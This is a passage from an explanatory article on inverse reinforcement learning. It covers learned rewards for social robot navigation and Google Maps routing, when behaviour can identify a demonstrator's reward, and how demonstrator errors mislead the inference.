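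The learned reward penalised moving with the flow much less than moving against or across it. The robot was then tested in a scene that was not part of the training, with three streams of people. The direct path ran against the middle stream, and the robot joined one of the others. Over six runs, the robot's path was a mean distance of 0.9 from a simulated pedestrian's path, compared with 1.4 for the shortest path.

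Both the demonstrators and the reference pedestrian came from a crowd simulator that generates movement by optimising a function of this general kind. The assumption that the demonstrators were optimising something was therefore true by design, but it may not hold for real pedestrians. The shortest path is also an easy baseline to beat because it ignores people.

### Passing on the left or the right

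Two people who meet in a corridor can pass each other on the left or on the right, but averaging those two paths would lead to a collision. Each person's best move also depends on what the other does. Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues (2016), in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with both problems by jointly predicting the paths of everyone in the encounter, including the robot.

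Their model gives a probability to each pattern ψ of who passes whom on which side, and then to the exact movements *x* within that pattern:

$$P(\psi) \propto e^{\theta_{\text{side}} \cdot f_{\text{side}}(\psi)}, \qquad p(x \mid \psi) \propto e^{\theta_{\text{move}} \cdot f_{\text{move}}(x)}$$

Both parts have the maximum-entropy form. The robot picks the most probable pattern, follows its own part of the most probable movement, and replans five times a second.

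Kretzschmar and colleagues collected demonstrations by recording four people walking around an area of about 11 by 8 metres for an hour. The participants had to memorise newspaper articles at numbered spots and move to the next spot at a signal, which distracted them from walking and repeatedly put them in each other's way. A second dataset contained 12 minutes of pedestrians at a hotel entrance. The model predicted people's positions in recordings not used for training more accurately than several existing methods, including the social forces model, in which goals attract pedestrians and obstacles repel them.

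Ten people then watched animated paths and judged whether each came from a human. They rated 79 per cent of the real paths as human, 68 per cent of the learned model's and 35 per cent of the social forces model's. The learned paths looked fairly human on screen, but the test did not put people near a moving robot.

In another test, the learned model controlled a simulated walker who had to get past two pedestrians in a hallway. A conventional planner, which assumed that people would keep walking at a constant velocity, either came too close or got stuck. With a planned gap of 0.2 metres, it came within 0.16 metres of the pedestrians. Raising the planned gap to 0.8 metres kept it 0.38 metres away, but it then found no path in 60 per cent of the time steps and had to stop. The learned model stayed 0.34 metres away and never had to stop. However, the test favours a model that assumes cooperation,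 because the pedestrians were recordings of people stepping aside for someone else and moved out of the way whatever the planner did.

Gonon and Billard (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Pedestrian–robot Coordination*, tried a similar approach on a robotic wheelchair among people who didn't know about the experiment. They also used one shared reward for everyone's movements. It had four features: acceleration, deviation from the preferred velocity, closeness to others, and a measure of how soon two people would collide if neither changed course. The collision measure was new in IRL. It adds information that closeness doesn't provide, since two friends walking side by side are in no danger, but two people several metres apart may need to react at once if they are heading for each other.

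Gonon and Billard learned the weights from only 22 scenes in a shopping mall, each lasting 4.8 seconds. They tested two versions of the model on 99 scenes from a university campus, counting a collision whenever two people came within 40 centimetres of each other. If everyone had kept a constant velocity, there would have been 38 collisions. The real pedestrians had 2, and the two versions of the model produced 4 and 0. For the first four seconds of each scene, both versions also predicted people's positions more accurately than the method of Kretzschmar and colleagues.

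The wheelchair then made five trips of about 15 metres along a busy campus corridor. It completed four, but a supervisor had to stop it on the other when it tried to pass between two people standing still, one of them distracted. In general, the pedestrians did more than the wheelchair to prevent collisions.

The wheelchair's trouble is compatible with the low collision counts. For those counts, Gonon and Billard optimised everyone's path together under the learned reward, so all the simulated pedestrians cooperated, whereas the distracted person in the corridor did not. The tracking system also wrongly estimated that one of the standing people was moving, and the wheelchair had difficulty following its planned path. At another point, its plans alternated between passing someone on the left and on the right, which made it hard to carry out either.

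### Asking the people in the hallway

In *Learning Human-Aware Robot Navigation from Physical Interaction via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Kollmitz, Koller and colleagues let people teach a robot by pushing it. Each of 13 participants stood in a hallway while a robot with a force-sensitive shell drove towards them, and they pushed the robot onto the path they wanted it to take.

The reward had only four parameters to learn. Kollmitz (2021), in *Perception and Learning for Mobile Robots in Populated Environments*, gave a formula that, apart from a ban on hitting obstacles, amounts to

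$$R = -c\,\ell - a\,d^{2} - p\,e^{-\sigma r^{2}}$$

Here ℓ is the length of a step, *d* is the robot's distance from the shortest path, and *r* is its distance from the person. *p* and σ set how strongly the robot avoids being near the person and how quickly this avoidance fades with distance. *a* influences how early the robot moves aside. A large value keeps it on the direct path for longer, which may make people wonder whether it has noticed them.

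Each participant corrected two runs, and the robot updated its reward in under two minutes. After two more corrected runs, the robot updated its reward again. It then drove past on its own along three paths in random order, and the participant wasn't told where the paths came from. One followed the learned reward, one replayed a path the participant had steered earlier with a joystick, and one only avoided obstacles.

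Every participant rated the obstacle-avoidance path as too close. Most found the learned path comfortable, but many also rated it as somewhat too close. Kollmitz was surprised that many had the same complaint, though less strongly, about the path they had steered themselves.

The inference reproduced the demonstrations closely. The learned paths were similar to the ones people had pushed the robot along in length, closest distance to the person and how early the robot moved aside. But the demonstrations understated how much space people wanted. Kollmitz observed that participants tolerated slightly unpleasant paths before they intervened. Some did not touch the robot in the second round and later rated its path as too close. The algorithm had treated these uncorrected paths as examples of what they wanted.

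Kollmitz also suggested that people may accept a robot closer to them when they know they can influence it. If so, their preferences while teaching the robot differ from their preferences afterwards, and more demonstrations of the same kind would not reveal the difference.

People can also demonstrate their preferences in virtual reality, without a physical robot. The University of Bonn's *Personalized Human-Robot Interaction* describes an interface for doing this, after which the robot learns a controller in simulation. People felt more comfortable interacting with the resulting robot. Unlike pushing a robot, a virtual demonstration doesn't require the robot to be within reach.

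### Waiting at a doorway

When two people meet at a narrow doorway, one may have to wait where the other has room to come through. The right place to wait depends on the shape of the room, which is hard to capture with a few hand-chosen features. *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kathuria, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces those features with a neural network. Its inputs include an image of the room from above, the recent paths of the robot and the person, and the robot's goal. It outputs a map with a reward for each cell of a 60-by-60 grid, and the robot uses the latest map to plan a new path every 0.2 seconds.

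Kathuria and colleagues had only 15 demonstrations, all from human experts using a simulator. They enlarged this dataset by adding paths from six random starting points near the robot's position. The added paths made the reward map noisy, and the robot could get stuck on an isolated cell with a high reward, so they also penalised the network for giving neighbouring cells very different rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* addresses a shortage of good demonstrations differently, by also learning from failed ones.

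The test had 13 new combinations of starting points and goals in the same simulated scene, with five runs of each. The simulated person never gave way. With the new smoothing method, the robot succeeded in about 92 per cent of runs, compared with about 82 per cent for deep maximum-entropy IRL without it. A standard collision-avoidance algorithm called ORCA, following the shortest path, deadlocked in 10 of the 13 cases. Adding a rule that sent the robot back to its starting point after a deadlock raised the success rate to about 82 per cent, but the robot took about 30 seconds longer on average than with a learned reward.

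The difference between 82 and 92 per cent amounts to six or seven runs out of 65. The rule failed mainly in two cases where the robot started in the person's way, so a better rule about where to wait might have done as well as IRL, though someone would have had to write it. The learned system also used ORCA to avoid collisions, much as some urban driving systems use a safety filter, so its success rate does not show how safe the learned reward would be on its own. Both the person and the robot were simulated.

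### Routes for the whole world

Google Maps had plenty of demonstrations, and the difficulty was processing them. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) trained on 110 million trips over a road network of 200 million states.

Google had a practical reason to learn a reward instead of a policy. The reward gives each road segment a score that is the same for every destination, apart from a fixed adjustment at the end of the trip. Google can therefore compute the scores once, store them, and use a fast search algorithm to find the best route whenever someone asks for directions.

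Training is harder. Maximum-entropy IRL takes every possible route to the destination into account, which is slow on a large map. Finding only the best route is much cheaper, but methods that do this cope poorly with the noise in human choices. Barnes and colleagues combined the two in a method called receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP). For each demonstrated trip, it works as follows:

1. Find the best route to the destination from every road segment, using the current reward and a standard shortest-path algorithm.
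2. Starting from the values of these routes, apply the softened Bellman equation *H* times.
3. From points along the demonstrated trip, predict noisy choices for *H* steps and the best route after that.
4. Change the reward to bring the prediction closer to the demonstration.

With an unlimited *H*, this is maximum-entropy IRL. Setting *H* to 10 gave the most accurate routes and made training 70 per cent faster. Barnes and colleagues suggested that people may plan in a similar way, considering many options nearby and approximating further ahead. They also compressed the road network and trained a separate model for each region, but the final training run still took 1.4 years of GPU time.

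They compared several algorithms and types of reward function in nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Manila and Nottingham. The table gives the percentage of car trips on which the best route under the learned reward exactly matched the driver's.

| Method | Weighted features | Neural network | One parameter per segment | Network and segment parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best route only | 42.4 | 42.4 | 48.5 | 46.8 |
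| Bayesian IRL (most probable reward) | 45.2 | 46.2 | 49.0 | 49.9 |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2 | 45.4 | 49.2 | 50.1 |
| RHIP | 45.5 | 46.3 | 49.3 | 50.3 |

The fastest route matched 40.3 per cent of trips, and a version with hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads matched 42.7 per cent. The last three methods in the table differ by about a point at most, so RHIP's main advantage over maximum entropy is speed. Giving every road segment its own parameter made a larger difference, raising the match rate of each of these methods by about four points over the weighted features.

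Worldwide, exact matches for cars rose from 42.8 per cent with the hand-tuned version to 49.6 per cent, which is the 16 per cent relative improvement that Rawat and Rust cite. About half of the car routes still differed from the driver's somewhere, though often only slightly. Rawat and Rust's figure of 24 per cent is for mopeds and other two-wheelers in the nine metropolitan areas, where matches rose from about 45 to 56 per cent.

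Some of the segment parameters correct errors in the map. The map wrongly marked one road in Nottingham as private because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model learned a large positive reward for that segment. This improves the directions, but anyone who read the reward as a list of preferences would wrongly conclude that drivers especially liked that road. Such a parameter also provides no information about other roads.

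All the demonstrations came from people using the app's navigation mode, and some of them probably took a route because the app suggested it. An exact match may therefore show that the driver followed directions rather than that they preferred the route. Barnes and colleagues acknowledged that the model would learn some rewards that do not reflect what travellers want, even after they had filtered out many poor routes.

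### What newer systems use

IRL still has a clear advantage in route planning, where the road network changes slowly and stored scores stay useful. A robot in a crowd has to respond to people who are constantly moving, and several systems from 2026 do this without inferring a reward.

In *Trajectory Learning with Graph Representations for Social Robot Navigation*, Kartal, Kilic and colleagues (2026) train a network directly on recorded human trajectories. They argue that hand-written rewards reduce social behaviour to fixed criteria and that inverse reinforcement learning requires heavy computation. To limit the drift that affects behaviour cloning, their network learns to predict whole trajectories instead of single actions, and it also predicts how the crowd will move. Their system outperformed established data-driven methods in simulation and on a real-world dataset.

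Another option is to adjust a trained policy using a hand-written reward. *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering* (2026) starts from a diffusion policy, a network that generates actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The network stays fixed while the robot learns online to steer it towards local conventions, such as passing pedestrians on the left. The robot receives a positive reward only when it reaches its destination while avoiding pedestrians.

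*RANGER* (2026), a system for robots that navigate by camera, also uses manually designed objectives, one for each skill. The paper lists this as a limitation because the robot does not learn social norms from human behaviour, and leaves that to future work.

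## Can the inferred reward be the one the demonstrator had in mind?

Suppose an observer watches a demonstrator forever, in every state, and knows exactly how the person's choices depend on their reward. The observer can then learn the whole policy but usually not the reward function, because many reward functions produce the same policy. Identifiability is the extent to which behaviour determines the reward behind it. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out which differences between reward functions can't be determined from behaviour under the standard behavioural models. Some of these differences never matter, but others have effects that appear only when the robot enters a new environment.

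### Different rewards, same behaviour

In the extreme case, if the observer assumes only that the demonstrator acts optimally, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behavior. A robot planning with that reward could do anything.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy either, but it changes how often a noisy demonstrator follows it. With β = 1 and *w* = 3, the person in the two-route example takes the detour on 73 per cent of trips, and doubling all the rewards raises this to 88 per cent. Doubling β has the same effect, so the observer can't work out the scale without knowing β. The scale doesn't affect a robot that plans with the learned reward alone, but it matters if an engineer adds a hand-written penalty.

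Potential shaping can change a reward much more drastically. Choose any number Φ(*s*) for each state, called its potential, and add γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for each step from *s* to *s*′. The robot then receives the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays back the potential of the state it leaves. Over a trip of *T* steps, almost everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

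The first term on the right shrinks toward zero as the trip gets longer if γ is below 1. In the two-route example, where γ = 1, it is zero if the goal has a potential of zero. The other term depends only on where the trip started, so every route from S gains or loses the same amount.

Take *w* = 3, and give the wet cell a potential of 5 and every other cell a potential of 0. The steps of the short route then earn:

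| | Towards the wet cell | Into the wet cell | Out of it | Into the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | −1 | −4 | −1 | −1 | −7 |
| Shaped reward | −1 | +1 | −6 | −1 | −7 |

The detour still earns −6. Anyone who read the shaped reward as a list of preferences would think the demonstrator likes stepping into water and dislikes getting out.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that positive scaling and potential shaping are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the best policies whatever the dynamics. They were considering rewards that engineers add to speed up learning, and they traced some well-known bugs to bonuses that are not potential shaping. For example, if a robot collects 5 for entering one dry cell and loses nothing when it leaves, it can step in and out forever for a net gain of 3 each time.

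### What each kind of demonstrator reveals

An observer who sees only one environment can miss other changes to the reward too, including one that Skalse and Abate call S′-redistribution. It changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average the same, so outcomes that never happen can have any reward. Suppose a step across a slippery cell fails one time in ten. The person might lose 1 for every attempt, or lose nothing when they succeed and 10 when they slip. Both average −1 per attempt, so an observer can't tell from the person's choices on this floor whether they dislike the effort or the slipping.

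The table summarises what Skalse and Abate proved about a robot that stays in the demonstrator's environment. Their "Boltzmann-rational" model is the one Ramachandran and Amir assumed, in which the person chooses one action at a time.

| Demonstrator | Rewards that still fit | Do they agree on the best policies? | Do they rank all policies alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal, but may ignore some equally good actions | Any that make the chosen actions optimal | No | No |
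| Optimal, and uses every optimal action | Any that make exactly those actions optimal | Yes | Rarely |
| Boltzmann-rational | The true reward, changed by potential shaping and S′-redistribution | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum causal entropy | The true reward, changed by potential shaping and S′-redistribution | Yes | Yes |

A reward of zero everywhere usually fits only the demonstrator in the top row. Under the other three models, someone with that reward would use every action, which real demonstrators with a goal don't do.

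Two rewards can share a best policy and still rank other policies differently. A perfect demonstrator's detour fits both *w* = 2.1 and *w* = 2,000, but only with *w* = 2,000 is dawdling on the detour for an extra 100 steps better than splashing through the wet cell. This difference matters if the robot cannot carry out the best policy and must use another. A noisy demonstrator's choices distinguish the two values, because how often they choose the worse option shows how much worse they think it is. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling.

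The two noisy models leave the same kind of gap, but applying them to the same behaviour generally gives different families of rewards. The observer therefore has to choose the right model, and choosing the wrong one can do far more damage than the gap itself.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, measured the gap for maximum causal entropy. Rearranging the softened Bellman equation gives

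$$R(s,a) = \log P(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

An observer with unlimited data knows the action probabilities and the dynamics, but not the value function *V*. Cao and colleagues proved that *V* could be any function of the state, and that each choice of *V* gives exactly one reward that produces the observed behaviour.

The two-route grid has nine cells outside the goal and four actions in each, so a full reward table contains 36 numbers. The action probabilities in each cell must add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only 27 independent numbers. The other nine, one for each cell, remain free. People may choose an action because they like it or because they like where it leads, and their behaviour in one environment does not separate these reasons.

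### When the environment changes

The ambiguity about the reward that remains after learning from a noisy demonstrator is harmless if the robot plans in the same environment with the same discount factor, because all the remaining rewards rank its policies the same way. But a major reason for inferring a reward was to use it in other environments, where those rewards may rank policies differently.

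Suppose the slippery floor gets worse and half of all attempts to cross the cell fail, so the robot needs two attempts on average. The expected penalty for crossing is now 2 if the reward penalises every attempt by 1, and 10 if it penalises only slips, by 10 each. On the old floor, both rewards gave an expected penalty of about 1.1. If there is a dry way round with a penalty of 5, a robot with the first reward will cross and a robot with the second will go round.

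Potential shaping can cause a similar problem. Suppose an IRL algorithm has learned the shaped reward from the two-route example and stored it as a table with one number for each cell and action. Builders then make an opening above the wet cell:

```
+---+---+---+---+---+
|                   |
+   +---+   +---+   +
| S       ~       G |
+---+---+---+---+---+
```

In the old building, going up from the wet cell meant bumping into the wall. This had a reward of −1, like any other step, so the table gives −1 for this action. In the new building, the same action leads to the top row, so the robot can collect its reward for entering the wet cell and leave through the opening without having the 5 subtracted.

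| Route from S to G | Intended reward | Learned table |
|---|---|---|
| Straight through the wet cell | −7 | −7 |
| Along the top row | −6 | −6 |
| Into the wet cell and up through the opening | −9 | −4 |

The demonstrator would stay dry, but the robot wades through the water for no benefit. If an algorithm could identify which part of the table came from a potential, it could recalculate that part for the new layout, and the robot would behave correctly. However, behaviour in the old building does not show which numbers reflect preferences and which come from shaping.

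A new discount factor causes trouble too. If the algorithm learned the reward with γ and the robot plans with γ′, the shaping terms no longer cancel, and the robot's total on a long trip changes by

$$-\Phi(s_0) + (\gamma - \gamma')\sum_{t} \gamma'^{\,t}\, \Phi(s_{t+1})$$

The sum depends on the route. Even if γ and γ′ are almost equal, a large enough potential can change which route is best.

Skalse and Abate proved that this is a general problem. After any change in the dynamics, or any change in the discount factor in an environment where actions matter, the rewards that fit the old behaviour include some that are as far apart as Skalse and Abate's distance measure allows. This worst-case result depends on allowing arbitrarily large rewards. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, limited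 the size of the rewards and proved that a reward learned from one demonstrator also works reasonably well under sufficiently similar dynamics. A learned reward is therefore more likely to work for a robot that moves to a slightly different floor than for one that moves to a building with new doors.

### Assuming that only the state matters

One remedy is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. This rules out the misleading table, which gives −6 for going right from the wet cell and −1 for going up from it. It still allows the intended reward, which can be written as −1 for each step that starts in a dry cell and −4 for each step that starts in the wet one.

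For deterministic dynamics, Cao and colleagues found exactly when this assumption is enough. Two states are linked if the demonstrator can reach either one in a single step from the same state. If chains of links connect all the states, a noisy demonstrator's behaviour determines the reward up to an added constant.

A robot that patrols a chessboard and has to move one square at every step fails this test. Its squares alternate between black and white, so adding 1 to the reward of every black square and subtracting 1/γ from that of every white square leaves its behavior unchanged. The discounted loss on each white square cancels the gain on the black square before it. If the robot may stand still on even one square, the colors no longer have to alternate and the ambiguity disappears. The two-route grid passes because a robot that walks into a wall stays where it is.

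Adversarial IRL relies on a condition of this kind to separate the reward from the effects of the training environment. Cao and colleagues pointed out that the condition, as published, did not state precisely what role the choice of actions plays, and that it was insufficient on some readings.

An observer can partly test the assumption that the demonstrator's reward depends only on the state. A state-only reward has one unknown value for each state but must account for the probability of every action in every state, so most policies do not fit any such reward. If the demonstrator's policy does not fit one, the observer should drop the assumption. The assumption is false, for example, for a driver who dislikes braking hard, because that driver cares about actions as well as places.

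Known features can help in the same way. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested a 400-state economic model of a firm's investment decisions. Observing the firm under two sets of conditions was not enough to determine an unrestricted reward. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, they recovered it exactly, though exact recovery requires the list of features to be right.

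### Watching the same person in different environments

Watching the demonstrator in the building with the new opening would quickly show that the misleading table is wrong. The table predicts that they will usually go through the opening, but they usually go along the top row.

Cao and colleagues proved that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant. Each environment has its own dynamics and its own value function, but the person's reward is the same in both:

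$$\log P_1(a \mid s) + V_1(s) - \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} p_1(s' \mid s,a)\, V_1(s') \;=\; \log P_2(a \mid s) + V_2(s) - \gamma_2 \sum_{s'} p_2(s' \mid s,a)\, V_2(s')$$

This gives one linear equation for each state and action, and the only unknowns are the values *V*<sub>1</sub> and *V*<sub>2</sub>. Rolland and colleagues turned the requirement that the environments differ enough into a condition that a computer can check. Let |*S*| be the number of states and *P*<sub>a</sub> the matrix of transition probabilities for action *a*, with a superscript for the environment. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

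$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 P^{1}_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 P^{2}_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I-\gamma_1 P^{1}_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2 P^{2}_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2|S|-1$$

There are 2|*S*| unknown values, and the rank is the number of independent equations relating them. The missing equation corresponds to the constant. Adding a constant to every reward is harmless in a task that never ends. In the two-route example, where one route has four steps and the other has six, it is harmless only if the robot keeps collecting the constant after it reaches the goal.

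The environments do not have to differ much. In one experiment, Rolland and colleagues used two versions of a 100-cell grid. The agent moved to a random neighbouring cell on 20 per cent of steps in one version and 40 per cent in the other, which was enough to recover the reward up to a constant. Changing only the discount factor was also enough. This is like watching two people who have the same tastes but differ in patience.

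However, no number of environments is enough to identify the demonstrator's reward if the state includes something that changes independently of everything else, as the weather does in many models. A pedestrian may love sunshine, but this never shows in their choices if they cannot affect the weather. A robot that cannot affect the weather either does not need to know about this preference.

Rolland and colleagues therefore also gave a weaker condition for transfer. If watching an expert in the new environment would not rule out any more rewards, then every reward that fits the old observations gives optimal behaviour there. They tested this on a windy grid with 400 states. After watching four experts, each under a different wind distribution, they could not identify the reward, but a policy trained on the inferred reward was optimal under a new distribution.

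These results assume that the observer knows each policy exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed that satisfying the rank condition can be badly misleading when the number of demonstrations is finite. Suppose an agent prefers room 1 to room 0. In the first environment, its actions don't affect where it goes next. In the second, a single action in room 0 has a tiny effect. The rank condition holds however tiny the effect is, but the opposite reward, which favours room 0, explains the behaviour almost as well, and a finite sample may not reveal the difference. A robot given the opposite reward then tends to leave room 1 in a third environment, where it could choose to stay.

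Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replaced the yes-or-no condition with an angle θ that measures how different the two environments are. If each expert's behaviour is within ε of optimal under the learned reward, the loss in any new environment is at most a constant times ε / sin²(θ/2). Halving a small angle roughly quadruples this bound. The constant can be very large, so the result is more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for certifying a particular robot. In their experiments on a windy grid, with a thousand to a million demonstrations per expert, stronger winds increased the difference between the two environments and made the learned reward more accurate.

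### Choosing where to watch

For a robotics lab, changing the friction of a surface or the weight of an object is often cheaper than paying a skilled operator for another demonstration. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the algorithm choose the environment for each demonstration. It first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then picks the one expected to reveal the most about parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

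They tested this on sets of 100 random mazes with a simulated expert. A version that skipped the initial cycle needed only 20 demonstrations to do as well as cycling through the mazes did with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the cells it could reach.

Villin and colleagues also tested several methods on randomly generated environments, giving each one 100 demonstrations and then measuring its loss in 1,000 environments it had not seen. The table gives the largest loss in any of the new environments, averaged over 20 runs. In the evenly varied training sets, all the environments differed from one another by a similar amount.

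| Method | Evenly varied training set | Unevenly varied training set |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, choosing environments without an initial cycle | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| IRL, cycling through environments | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| IRL in one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |

IRL using demonstrations from one environment did worse than copying the expert, contrary to the usual argument that rewards transfer better than policies. In these tests, IRL had the advantage only when it could compare the expert's behaviour across environments. The environments were small and artificial, so the numbers do not carry over directly to robots, but the theory predicts the same problem at any scale. Villin and colleagues proved that more demonstrations reduce only part of the loss in a new environment. The rest comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment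 but do not affect behaviour in any of the old ones.

### Keeping every reward that fits

An algorithm can report the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function that makes the demonstrator's policy optimal, instead of trying to find the one true reward. *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) studies how errors in the estimated policy and dynamics affect these rewards, and how much those errors worsen the performance of a robot that uses one of the rewards in another environment.

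If a perfect demonstrator takes the detour and the penalty for each step is fixed at 1, the feasible set is every *w* of at least 2. Suppose the robot moves to a building where the dry route takes 14 steps and the short route still takes 4. The short route is better only if *w* is below 10, and the feasible set includes values on both sides of 10. A robot with the whole feasible set can detect this ambiguity and either ask someone or take the dry route to be safe, whereas a robot with a single inferred value would choose a route without detecting it.

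A Bayesian method also keeps many possible rewards, but more demonstrations of the same kind do not help it choose between rewards that predict exactly the same behaviour. Their relative probabilities remain those set by the prior, so the resulting distribution may look informative even where it only reflects the engineer's initial beliefs.

The feasible set is hard to use. It contains infinitely many rewards, so no algorithm can list them. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) shows that estimating the set from demonstrations is inefficient when there are many states, even if the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The set also doesn't show how wrong an excluded reward is. On the grid, the set excludes both *w* = 1.9, which makes the demonstrated detour only 0.1 worse than the short route, and *w* = 0, which makes the detour 2 worse. *Reward Compatibility* (2025)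 therefore proposes grading rewards outside the set by how wrong they are.

### When good behaviour is enough

To repeat a task in the same place, a robot can use any reward that leads to the right behaviour, even if it is not the demonstrator's true reward. For example, the misleading reward for the gated road in Nottingham does not make Google Maps' directions worse.

Economists who want to predict the effect of a new tax usually need the reward itself. Rawat and Rust describe a study of car ownership in Denmark, where taxes on new cars have long been among the highest in the world. The tax had hardly changed, so past behaviour could not show directly what a cut would do, and a model that only copied that behaviour could not have predicted it. The researchers instead inferred people's preferences and used them to simulate other tax rates. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and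 raising the tax on petrol could make most people better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

Robots fall between these cases. A delivery robot that always uses the same corridors only needs to behave well in them, but one that will work in many buildings needs a reward that is right about everything that might matter in those buildings. For instance, if it has learned a penalty for going near people from demonstrations in wide corridors, it should also learn from demonstrations in narrow ones before anyone relies on that penalty there.

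## What happens when the demonstrator makes mistakes?

Several reward functions may fit the demonstrations even if the observer has a perfect model of the demonstrator's behaviour. In practice the model is also wrong to some degree, because people slip, misjudge distances, think only a few steps ahead and overlook doors. The harm this causes depends largely on whether the mistakes are random or systematic.

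### Random slips

Noisy behavioural models allow for random slips, but the observer has to decide how common slips are. In the two-route example, a person who takes the detour on 8 trips out of 10 reveals only that β(*w* − 2) = log 4. The inferred penalty for the wet cell therefore depends on β:

$$w = 2 + \frac{\log 4}{\beta}$$

| β | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred *w* | 4.77 | 3.39 | 2.69 |

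With β = 0.5, the observer assumes the person makes mistakes often, so only a strong dislike of water could explain 8 detours in 10. If the observer assumes mistakes are rare, with β = 2, the two wet trips suggest only a mild dislike.

On this grid, the choice of β doesn't change the robot's route, because the detour is best for any *w* above 2. But in a building where staying dry takes four extra steps, the detour is worthwhile only if *w* is above 4, so a robot that learned with β = 0.5 would stay dry and one that learned with β = 1 or 2 would go through the water.

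The observer can measure β from a choice where the reward is already known. Suppose the same person chooses between two dry corridors, one of 4 steps and one of 6. The shorter one is better by 2 whatever *w* is, so they take it on 73 per cent of trips if β = 0.5, 88 per cent if β = 1 and 98 per cent if β = 2. This assumes they are equally careful in both places, but people may be more careful near water.

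### Systematic errors

A systematic error pushes a person's choices in the same direction every time. The table gives four examples on the two-route grid. In each one, the observer assumes that the person plans well and knows the building.

| The person's error | Real *w* | What they do | What the observer infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is short-sighted (discount factor 0.5 instead of 1) | 1 | Always takes the detour | *w* is at least 2 |
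| Wrongly believes the top row has a wet cell too | 5 | Always takes the short route | *w* is at most 2 |
| Doesn't know that the top row leads to the goal | 5 | Always takes the short route | *w* is at most 2 |
| Is still learning how unpleasant wet shoes are | 5 | Makes five short trips, then five detours | *w* is 2 |

The short-sighted person avoids the water because it comes early in the trip. With a discount factor of 0.5, the wet cell on the second step lowers their discounted reward by 0.5, while the detour's two extra steps come at the end and together lower it by only 0.09. Without discounting, the short route would have been better for them, with a total reward of −5 compared with −6.

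More demonstrations make this worse. Suppose the observer repeats the earlier Bayesian calculation with β = 1 and starts by treating the whole numbers from 0 to 6 as equally likely. After ten detours, the probability it assigns to the true value, 1, falls from 14 per cent to about one in a million, so the observer would have done better to ignore the demonstrations.

The person who doesn't know where the top row leads has fewer options than the observer thinks. Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan studied this kind of mistake by the observer and, according to Skalse and Abate, showed that it can be catastrophic. On the grid, a robot that infers a low *w* from this person will keep taking them through water they hate.

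### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal the error

An obvious idea is to infer the person's errors along with their reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy and includes all of the person's biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, *p*(*R*). Here are four explanations of someone who always takes the detour:

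| What the person wants | How they plan |
|---|---|
| To avoid water and extra steps | Well |
| Nothing | They take the detour whatever they want |
| To make each move of the detour, for its own sake | They pick the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To walk through water and take extra steps | They always pick the worst plan |

All four explanations predict the same behaviour. In fact, any reward function fits, because one can always pair it with a planner that ignores it and produces the observed policy. Watching the person in other buildings doesn't help, since the same explanations fit whatever they do there.

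Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward. Their argument has three steps:

1. A program that produces the planner and the reward needs only a little more code to produce the policy. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
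2. A short program can turn the policy into the explanation that the person wants nothing, or that they value each move for its own sake. Both are therefore close to the simplest possible.
3. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner seek the worst outcome leaves the policy unchanged. The sensible explanation and its exact opposite are therefore about equally simple.

The proof assumes a programming language in which these operations take little code, as they do in ordinary languages. One could design a language in which the sensible explanation has the shortest program, but that would only hide an assumption about which explanation is sensible in the design of the language.

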